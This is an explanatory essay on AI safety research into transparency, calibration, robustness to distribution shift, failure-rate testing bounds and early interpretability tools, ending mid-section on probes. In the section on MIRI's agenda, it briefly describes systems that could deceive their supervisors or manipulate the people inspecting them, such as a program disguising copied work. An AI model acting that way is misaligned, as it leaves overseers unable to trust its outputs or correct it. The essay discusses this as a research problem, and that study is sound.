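# Transparency, understandability and robustness to distribution shift: research directions for reducing risks from advanced AI

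## Why good test results do not rule out bad failures

Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, want machine-learning systems to be transparent, understandable and robust to distribution shift. A transparent system lets people inspect the reasons behind its outputs. An understandable one lets them use what they find to explain and predict its behaviour. A robust one keeps working, or at least fails mildly, under distribution shift, when its inputs stop resembling the data it learned from. In 2015 and 2016, a few machine-learning researchers and a funder named these as technical directions that might make accidents with advanced AI less likely. They also wanted to prevent such systems from failing in severe ways nobody expected.

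All of this work starts from the fact that a system can pass its tests and still fail badly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that control theory lets engineers build aircraft with a validated, extremely low chance of failure, and that modern machine learning has no equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, found that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

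### How a network learns, and what a test score measures

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation, which feeds into the next layer. In a network that handles images, the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns these patterns during training, without a programmer specifying them.

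Take a network that should tell cats from dogs. Its developers collect photographs with the right answers attached and choose a loss function, a formula that turns each output into a number for how wrong it is. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights a little, in whatever direction lowers the average loss on a batch of examples, and repeats this many times. The quantity it pushes down is

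average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

Statisticians call this the empirical risk, as explained in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. It stands in for the average loss over all possible examples, which nobody can collect. Language model training starts the same way, with passages of text as the examples and predicting the text as the task. Because the risk is an average, a situation that occurs once in a million examples contributes only about a millionth of it, unless the loss there is enormous, so training puts very little pressure on the model to handle rare cases well.

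To test the result, developers hold back some examples and measure accuracy on those. A good score shows that the network did more than memorise. The reasoning is that of an opinion poll: a random sample tells you about the population it came from and about no other. For a network, that population is the training distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the match between training and test data as a contract that deployment often breaks. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution of inputs in actual use, then

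error on Q = error on P + the price of changing from P to Q

An ordinary test estimates the first term on the right. It contains no information about the second.

### When use stops resembling training

Sometimes the inputs change but the right answer for each one does not. For example, a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs may be given cartoons. Dive into Deep Learning describes a more serious case, in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate. A classifier could then separate sick from healthy almost perfectly, because the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and other ways. Among the people the test was meant for, the sick and the healthy would not differ so much in these other ways. Dive into Deep Learning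 says the flaw probably could not be fixed by conventional methods.

In other cases the inputs stay the same but the correct output for a given input changes. Americans in different regions use different words for soft drinks, so the correct translation of a sentence that mentions them depends on the region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. Someone who monitors only the inputs will not notice this kind of shift.

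A system may also encounter kinds of things that its training never included. A classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" has to label a fox as one or the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

Real shifts are often hard to sort into these kinds, or even to confirm. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts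 in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker overall.

Slower changes are easier to measure. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. The model had not changed, but it performed modestly worse. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom develop sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

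No method that learns from training data alone can cope with every shift. Suppose some kind of input never occurs in training but does occur in use, and the answer is always yes or no. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, which differ only in that the right answers for that kind of input are reversed. Both worlds produce identical training data, so the method produces the same network in both, and that network is wrong in at least one of them. More data of the kind already collected does not help. Every robustness method therefore relies on some assumption about how use relates to training, and Zhao says the most common mistake in the area is failing to check whether that assumption is believable.

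### Averages and worst cases

A small calculation shows how much an average can hide. A classifier is right on 99% of familiar inputs and on 30% of unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar inputs make up 2% of use. Over 10,000 uses:

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 30% | 97.6% |
| Errors | 98 | 140 | 238 |

The classifier scores 99% on familiar inputs and only slightly lower, 97.6%, on a fair sample of actual use. But the unfamiliar 2% of inputs produce 140 of the 238 errors, or about 59%, so making the classifier perfect on familiar inputs would still leave most of the errors.

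Average performance weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance is performance on the worst kind, however rare, which here is 30%. This figure depends on which kinds are included, so it means little without a list of them. A list of every conceivable situation would include some where the right answers are arbitrary, so no system could do well in the worst case, while a list that is too short leaves out the shift that matters.

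Average error rates also give harmless and dangerous errors the same weight. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured high-risk errors separately for 34 language models on a set of clinical questions. The mean high-risk error rate fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when the models received clean evidence along with the question, but the failures were concentrated in a few questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, 33 of them in a high-risk way, so asking a second model would not have helped much there. Several other questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged across the different ways of supplying information.

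Confidence scores would help if the classifier in the table reported low confidence on its 200 unfamiliar inputs, because a person could then check those. This depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers given with 90% confidence, for example, about 90% should be correct. But calibration is usually an average too. If the classifier always reported 97.6% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated over all 10,000 uses, but its scores would not show which inputs it was more likely to get wrong. If it always reported 99%, it would be perfectly calibrated on the familiar test data but overconfident by 69 percentage points on the unfamiliar inputs. Many networks also compute confidence by comparing the known classes with one another, so an input that belongs to none of them can still get a very high score.

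### What a clean record can show

Severe failures are often rare enough that testers see none. A system that gets through 10,000 independent tests without a severe failure may still have a failure rate above zero, so dividing failures by tests gives an unreliable estimate. It is more useful to calculate how high the rate could be without making that result surprising. If the system fails with probability p on each test, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, or about 3 in 10,000 for this system. At any rate above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

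Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. After 10,000 tests with no severe failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures for language models by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. At 100 million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 severe failures. The true number might be zero, but the tests do not rule out 30,000.

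A hundred million uses is not a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, so one question each from about a tenth of them would be enough. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses.

This is the favourable case, because the simple version of the calculation assumes the same probability of failure in every run, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes. Tests of language models often reuse a limited set of prompts, and prompts vary widely in how often they cause failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model. No failure appeared in 81.7% of the prompt and model pairs, while a small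 subset accounted for most of the failures, and some prompts failed all three times. If failures are concentrated in particular prompts like this, running 100 prompts 100 times each is closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000, and the bound is nearer 3 in 100 than 3 in 10,000. Three runs per prompt can also miss failures, since a prompt that fails one time in five will pass all three about half the time.

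The bound no longer holds if the inputs change, because it applies only to the population that the tests sampled. If unfamiliar inputs in the table grow from 2% of use to 10%, the same network's accuracy falls from 97.6% to 92.1%. For self-driving cars, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can fully characterise the mix of ordinary and critical situations on the road, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the measured safety of language models can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, which makes it hard to judge a product that uses one format from a score obtained with another.

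### Three responses

One response is to look inside the system. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for cars on images from a video-game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to recognize that texture. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. More test images from the engine could not have exposed the fault, but someone who could see what the detector relied on might have found it.

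However, a person can see what is inside a model without understanding it. Suppose a lender trains a model on data in which applicants in Oxford shoes repaid their loans and applicants in sneakers defaulted, and the model learns to decide by footwear. The model is transparent if a loan officer can find out that footwear drove a decision, and understandable if the officer can work out from this how it will treat a reliable applicant in sneakers, or many unreliable applicants who have bought Oxfords. A printout of every weight and activation in a large network gives a person plenty to inspect but almost nothing they can use to make such predictions.

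Another response is to deal with unfamiliar inputs by detecting them or by staying accurate on them. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, built a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them. In the table above, a detector that caught all 200 unfamiliar inputs would prevent 140 errors but also send 60 correct answers to a person for checking. Raising accuracy on those inputs from 30% to 90% would prevent 120 errors without sending any answers to a person. Detection is useful only up to a point, because a medical classifier that declines every image from a new scanner avoids mistakes on those images but doesn't help the patients.

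The remaining response is to make the worst failures rarer, regardless of the effect on average performance. Researchers search for inputs that produce severe harm, train the system on what they find, add separate systems that block dangerous outputs, and try to forecast failure rates too low for ordinary tests to reveal. Cutting severe failures from 30,000 to 300 per 100 million uses would raise the overall accuracy score by about 0.03 percentage points.

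## 2015 to 2017: how the directions were set out and why they were called neglected

In March and April 2015, Holden Karnofsky interviewed three machine-learning researchers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder (now Coefficient Giving) that was choosing causes to support. Chris Olah worked on visualising neural networks, Dario Amodei built speech recognisers at Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford. The published notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, are mostly a general introduction to machine learning. They include a short list of things a developer might want besides accuracy, such as transparency, calibration, fairness and lower memory use. In the notes, transparency means that the programmer can understand the reasoning behind a prediction. The researchers knew of some work on these goals, but much less than on accuracy.

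Amodei gave an example of the problem of unfamiliar inputs from his own job. The best speech recognisers got 6–7% of words wrong in clean recordings and about 30% in noisy ones. Engineers could add noise to quiet recordings and train on the result, which helps with the kinds of noise they thought to add. The more general problem of detecting a change in the distribution of a data stream appears only among topics that might matter later, once researchers had used up the easy gains from labelled examples.

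The notes hardly mention severe failures. Their list of goals that industry might neglect has one line on reducing the risks of AI, after government operations, technology for the developing world and the automation of elite jobs. But the same part of the notes recommends making the field think about its social impact and giving problems such as transparent AI enough attention, which seemed more important than speeding up machine learning.

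By August 2015 the list was more specific. In Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Amodei and Steinhardt recommended work on making systems' conclusions easier for people to understand and their performance more robust to changes in context. They also wanted systems to be calibrated well enough to separate predictions that are very likely right from those that rest on confusing data and "could be dramatically wrong".

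In May 2016 the funder made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky's post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed technical challenges worth working on. One was to make machine-learning methods more reliable and usable, which included transparency, understandability, and "robustness against or at least detection of" big shifts in the inputs. Detection was the fallback for when a system could not stay accurate. Karnofsky worried that a capable, goal-directed system might not notice a major change of context, and that its harmful behaviour might appear only in complicated real situations and not in testing. He did not think a catastrophic accident of this sort was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

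### "Concrete Problems" on distribution shift

A month later Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei gave his reasons in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. He had found a fair amount of earlier work on how learning systems go wrong, but it was scattered across unconnected parts of the literature and often dealt with only one application. He wanted a single agenda that took account of recent neural networks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes robustness to distribution shift among its five problems, but mentions transparency only in a one-line question in a list of related topics.

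Amodei and colleagues describe a model that is trained on one distribution, p₀, and then applied to another, p\*. Its developers have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p\*. They want the model to perform well on p\* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. In one of their examples, an agent that controls a power grid is confident but wrong that a region is short of power, and overloads the grid. Safety checks that are also learned models can fail in the same way. A vision system that confirms a route is clear may be wrong, without warning, on exactly the scenes where the driving system needs the check.

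Some of their solutions rely on the covariate shift assumption, that only the mix of inputs changes and the right answer for each input stays the same:

p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x)

where x is the input and y the right answer. Developers can then give each example the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that are more common in use count for more. Take a speech recogniser that gets 6% of words wrong in clean recordings and 30% in noisy ones. If 9,000 of 10,000 equally long test recordings are clean, its measured error is 8.4%. If half the recordings in actual use are noisy, each noisy test recording gets a weight of 5 and each clean one about 0.56, and the estimate rises to a correct 18%.

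Importance weighting works less well the further apart the distributions are. With only 10 noisy recordings in the 10,000, each would get a weight of 500, and those 10 would determine half of the estimate. With no noisy recordings, there would be nothing to weight. Amodei and colleagues' more basic objection is that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from actual use. If the assumption is false, the method still produces an estimate, with no sign that the estimate is wrong.

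Developers can avoid reweighting if their model family is well specified, that is, if it contains the true relationship between inputs and answers. The same model is then best under both distributions, and limited data is the only remaining source of error. But the true relationship is often too complicated for the family to contain. Very large neural networks reduce this problem but don't remove it, because developers can only identify relationships up to some level of complexity from a finite amount of data.

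Another option is to model how the data arise. A developer might assume, for example, that a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. These assumptions are usually easier to test because they also have consequences for the inputs, which developers can observe. But such models tend to do even worse when their form is wrong.

### Assuming less

Partially specified models make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. The simplest example in "Concrete Problems" is a linear relationship,

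y = w·x + v

where v is noise that averages zero at every x. Nobody has to know anything else about the noise. The average y lies on the same line at every x, so the w that predicts best for one range of inputs also predicts best for any other. Economists had developed a large set of tools on this principle, and Amodei and colleagues wanted machine learning to borrow them. They were unsure whether the tools would scale beyond simple situations and very cautious predictions. And even this small assumption can fail: if the true relationship bends outside the range of the training data, the line is wrong there.

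A more modest aim is to estimate how often a model is wrong on new data without having any of the right answers. The paper calls this unsupervised risk estimation. It might work even under an enormous shift, because a model with no hope of answering well only has to report a high error rate. Some methods assume that certain errors are independent of one another. A simplified case shows how that can replace labels. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b,

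agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three classifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and all three classifiers do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

However, networks that learned from the same data are unlikely to be independent. Three classifiers for the blood test developed on university students could all learn to detect age instead of disease. They would then agree on nearly every patient, and the formula would give them nearly perfect scores.

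Amodei and colleagues also suggest training on many different distributions in the hope that the model will perform well on a new one. Amodei had seen this approach work for speech recognition. They still recommend testing such a model on data very unlike any of its training sets, and giving it some way to predict when an input is too novel.

### What to do once a system knows it is out of its depth

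A system that detects an unfamiliar input must still decide what to do. The natural response is to ask a person, but it may not be clear what to ask when the output is complicated, such as a long transcript or a plan, and in an emergency there may be no time. The system could instead switch to a cautious policy. Control engineers had methods for this, such as reachability analysis, which restricts a system to states from which a known safe policy can still take over. Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined these methods with detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

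Systems that can act have more options. A robot that cannot make out what someone is saying can move closer. One that is unsure whether a chemical reaction is dangerous can test it in a controlled setting, and one that struggles with accents can practise on accented speech. People often do this, but the reinforcement learning systems of 2016, which learned by trial and error from rewards, rarely did. The paper suggests that popular test environments were too simple to require it.

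"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a component's output is guaranteed to meet certain conditions if its inputs do. Most learning systems come with only the implicit condition that the data they are used on match the training data, which is hard to check and rarely true. Amodei and colleagues wanted weaker conditions that engineers could reason about. A partially specified model is one way to provide them, because the data have to match only in the respects that the model specifies.

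They also proposed a first experiment, which was to train a leading speech system on a standard dataset and try to make its confidence accurate on noisy and accented speech. Its transcripts of that speech could be poor, but its performance on the original data should not get worse. Speech systems of the time were usually overconfident on such recordings. A more ambitious goal was one method that could estimate its own performance, or at least put bounds on it, across many tasks and unfamiliar datasets.

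### MIRI's stricter standard

The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose work was more mathematical, published its own agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) discuss distribution shift as "inductive ambiguity identification", which they consider the same underlying technical challenge. They want a system to recognise when its training data support more than one rule, and to ask which rule its users meant.

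They illustrate this with what they call a parable, in which the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it has learned to judge brightness. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had photographed different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

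One approach they discuss is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers a new input only if they all predict the same thing. Otherwise it asks a person and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. In the tank story, "Soviet" and "sunny" fit the training photographs equally well, but they disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks. When every hypothesis gives definite answers, each question eliminates at least one of them. A learner that starts with n hypotheses, one of them correct, therefore asks at most n − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

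That guarantee suits MIRI's standard. Taylor and colleagues have in mind guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and consider 95% accuracy insufficient where a single error could be catastrophic. But the guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is missing from the list, since the others may agree on a wrong answer. A version that tolerates this may need a number of human answers that grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. Efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple cases, such as short lists of hypotheses or linear rules with few variables, and nobody knew how to apply any of this to a large neural network.

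The two agendas differ more on transparency. Taylor and colleagues discuss it as part of "informed oversight", the problem of supervising a system that may be able to deceive its supervisor. Even a supervisor cleverer than the system may miss some misbehaviour, because it can be easier to commit than to detect. For example, a program that writes novels could copy one and disguise the copying. Looking at the system's internal reasons might help, and they call more transparent systems a good first step, but they point out that existing research had not dealt with systems that could manipulate the people inspecting them.

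Some of the same problems appear in Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, a later web page for a programme for PhD students that is now on hold. The page lists sample research topics that the funder gathered from its technical advisers and other AI researchers. Interpretability has its own heading, on the grounds that it could reveal problems that testing would miss and make a system easier to supervise. Another heading, reliability, includes distribution shift, calibration and deliberately misleading inputs. It also includes "extreme reliability for critical errors", meaning errors so harmful that developers would sacrifice a great deal to make them extremely unlikely. Taylor and colleagues had already called guarantees against significant mistakes indispensable in safety-critical systems. "Concrete Problems" mentions training for the worst case, or for a low probability of very bad results,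 only in its section on safe exploration, and adds that nobody had yet tried these methods with deep neural networks.

### Why so few people worked on this

Researchers neglected these directions partly because other work earned more credit. Steinhardt told Open Philanthropy that reviewers expected nearly every machine-learning paper to show a new algorithm beating an old one on some performance measure, even though such experiments often revealed little. A PhD student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers. These pressures favoured tasks with existing data over building new datasets, which robustness research needs to test systems on unfamiliar inputs. Olah added that researchers had too little incentive to explain things well. These were the impressions of a few insiders, and the incentives they described would explain the neglect of any slow or unfashionable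 topic, whether or not it concerned safety.

The notes also give a technical reason for the neglect. A single prediction can be marked right or wrong, but transparency and calibration are what the notes call "ensemble" properties, which depend on a whole model or a whole set of predictions. One confident mistake, for example, does not show poor calibration. This argument is weaker than it first looks, at least for calibration, because common loss functions penalise confident mistakes heavily on each example. Ordinary training therefore already encourages calibration on the training distribution, though this helps little under distribution shift.

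Theory had a similar gap. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute compiled in 2015, notes that mathematical guarantees for learning systems mostly assumed that examples were independent draws from one fixed distribution. Even under that assumption, a meaningful guarantee required prohibitively large amounts of data.

The benefits were also a long way off, so a researcher judged on this year's results had little reason to start work on these problems. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the five concrete problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. Karnofsky wrote that the culture and institutions of machine learning gave people little incentive to engage with the risks. He and his colleagues had asked 35 researchers for conversations and held 25. Most of the people they spoke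 to had not spent much time on the subject, but most of those with views were broadly supportive.

There was little money either. In 2015 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million, and Open Philanthropy another $1,186,000, for a grants programme run by the Future of Life Institute. The programme attracted about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. This suggests that researchers would take up the subject if someone paid for it, though it does not prove that there was $100 million of good work to fund, since applying takes little effort. The programme awarded $255,160 to Percy Liang at Stanford, Steinhardt's adviser, for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students,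 partly to train younger researchers and establish AI safety as a field.

### Would industry have done it anyway?

One might have expected companies to solve these problems without philanthropy, because they want their products to work. A speech recogniser that fails in a noisy room annoys customers, and Baidu was already paying Amodei to fix that. One of Karnofsky's own reservations was that well-funded AI labs had shown interest in reducing risks and might end up covering everything useful.

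A blogger asked Amodei why these directions were neglected and summarised his answer in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei said that transparency and safety tend to get too little investment because they are difficult and their benefits come more in the long run than in the short run. He also said that there were many more promising directions than researchers, so which ones got explored depended heavily on what those few people found interesting.

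This argument is about how much work industry would do, and it fits some problems better than others. Customers complain about background noise straight away, so a company has good reason to deal with it. A severe failure that occurs once in several million uses may produce no complaints until long after launch, and customers rarely see whether anyone understands a network's internals. The argument is also in some tension with Amodei's advice that safety research should be valuable as ordinary machine learning, even to people who do not care about long-term risks. The better a project meets that test, the more likely a company would have funded it. This problem affects his point about the shortage of researchers less, because even commercially useful directions can go unexplored when there are too few people.

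The objection still comes up. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) concludes that safety won't take care of itself, though it grants that one might expect it to, since safety becomes more valuable to developers as the stakes rise.

A related objection was that other people would do the work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand. Open Philanthropy considered this a substantial risk of starting early. It replied that the dangers might arrive sooner than expected, since many AI researchers in a survey had given a 10% chance that machines would match people in most professions within ten years. It added that a mature research field takes years to build and that some of the work would be useful in the meantime.

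### Would work on 2015 methods become obsolete?

Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky had thought, more specifically, that AI's methods would be so different by the time it transformed society that technical work from the 2010s would probably be irrelevant.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he now saw at least a 10% chance that AI would change society as much as the industrial revolution did ("transformative AI") within 20 years, and AI methods were less likely to change beyond recognition in that time. Second, after talking to more researchers about open problems, he concluded that there was a lot of work worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive. Even if a particular solution became outdated, the work could lead to better ones, clarify which properties a safe system needs,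 and train people who would later work on more advanced systems.

MIRI tried to keep its research from becoming obsolete by concentrating, in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, on difficulties that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, whatever its design. In Conn's transcript, by contrast, Amodei tells Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, that he found writing about smarter-than-human AI thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people had already built. He thought this would prepare them better for later systems. Both approaches have drawbacks, since a problem that applies to every possible design may be too abstract to test by experiment, and a result about one speech recogniser may not apply to the next.

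The problems remained after the systems of 2016 had been superseded. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made robustness and the monitoring of hazards two of its four research areas, this time partly in response to large language models. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both co-written "Concrete Problems", helped to write this roadmap too. In 2025, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argued that lessons from current models would carry over because future systems would largely be scaled-up versions of them, and that a safety method with no sign of working on today's models was therefore unlikely to work on later ones.

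## 2016 to 2020: the first tools for explaining a network's decisions

By 2016 researchers had several tools for investigating why a network had given a particular answer, but it was less clear what the tools were supposed to achieve. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability differed and sometimes conflicted.

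Lipton did find one common thread: people ask for an explanation when a test score leaves out something they care about. In one of his examples, a model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. The data supported this, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients less care, and a test on past records would not have revealed the problem.

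He distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent only if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. A weaker sense requires only that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Large networks were not transparent in either sense, so most of the tools produced post-hoc explanations.

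### From a gradient to a heat map

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an input that most affect the output. Suppose S is the score that an image classifier computes for "dog". For each pixel xᵢ, the software calculates

∂S/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, much like the one that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the values for all pixels. The software then usually drops the minus signs, rescales the numbers and draws each one as a brightness. If the score were 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0x₃, the first pixel would be brightest, the second two-thirds as bright and the third black.

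In that example the map is the same for every image. In a real network the gradient depends on the image, and Lipton warned that changing a single pixel could produce a very different map. Plain gradients also miss pixels whose effect has levelled off. If the score is near its maximum, a small change to an important pixel barely changes the score.

Researchers developed many variants to deal with such problems. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by how much each pixel differs from the blank. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero at each layer of the backward pass, which gives sharp, convincing pictures. GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels and gives a coarser map.

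Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a map reflecting what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and redrew the maps after each step. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and a method that combines it with GradCAM showed no change even when none of the trained weights were left. In a second network, which estimates children's age from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backprop maps for one X-ray were virtually indistinguishable before and after randomisation.

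With integrated gradients, the map's positive and negative values lost their correlation with the original almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the map after several steps. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the bird's outline survives even when the gradients are random.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used its shape. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produces similar pictures. People who see a dog's outline highlighted can easily mistake it for the reason the network answered "dog".

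*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that this result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the right answer, plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. So the original test is good evidence against trusting a map because it looks plausible, but weaker evidence against saliency maps in general.

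A map that passes the test can still be a poor explanation, because it can show where the important pixels are without showing what the network does with them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for the same photograph of a husky, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Saliency methods are still widely used. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends them for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to investigate further, because they need little compute to run on large models. It considers them insufficient for establishing how a model computes its answer, partly because different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers still use the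 randomisation test to check new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Simple stand-ins for a complicated model

Another approach is to explain a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it, called a surrogate. The best-known method, LIME (2016), fits a separate surrogate around each input to be explained. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from an email, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original.

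Suppose a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.30 without the word "free", to 0.88 without "invoice" and to 0.28 without either. The surrogate is then

score = 0.28 + 0.60 × (contains "free") + 0.02 × (contains "invoice")

so "free" accounts for most of the score. LIME needs only the model's outputs, which means that it also works on models whose internals are secret. A related method, SHAP, divides the output among the inputs with a formula from game theory.

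Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work the same way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that doesn't use it directly. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

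This objection is strongest when a judge or a defendant has to accept the explanation as it stands. A developer can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it, for example by removing "free" from a thousand emails. Barez and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps remain widely used for explanation and debugging.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation also uses gradients, but it changes the image to learn about the network. A researcher picks a neuron, calculates how each pixel affects its activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activation. Repeating the last two steps many times produces an image that strongly activates the neuron. When Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka did this in 2015, dog faces appeared all over the picture for some neurons. Lipton thought this was probably because the network's training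 images included so many animals.

These images give clues about what a neuron does, but people still have to interpret them. Even if one image activates a neuron strongly, very different images may activate it too. Barez and colleagues say that the later studies in this line, which Olah and others published from 2017, laid the foundation for research on circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation.

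### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers. They wanted to know what it means when a probe can identify a word's part of speech from these numbers.

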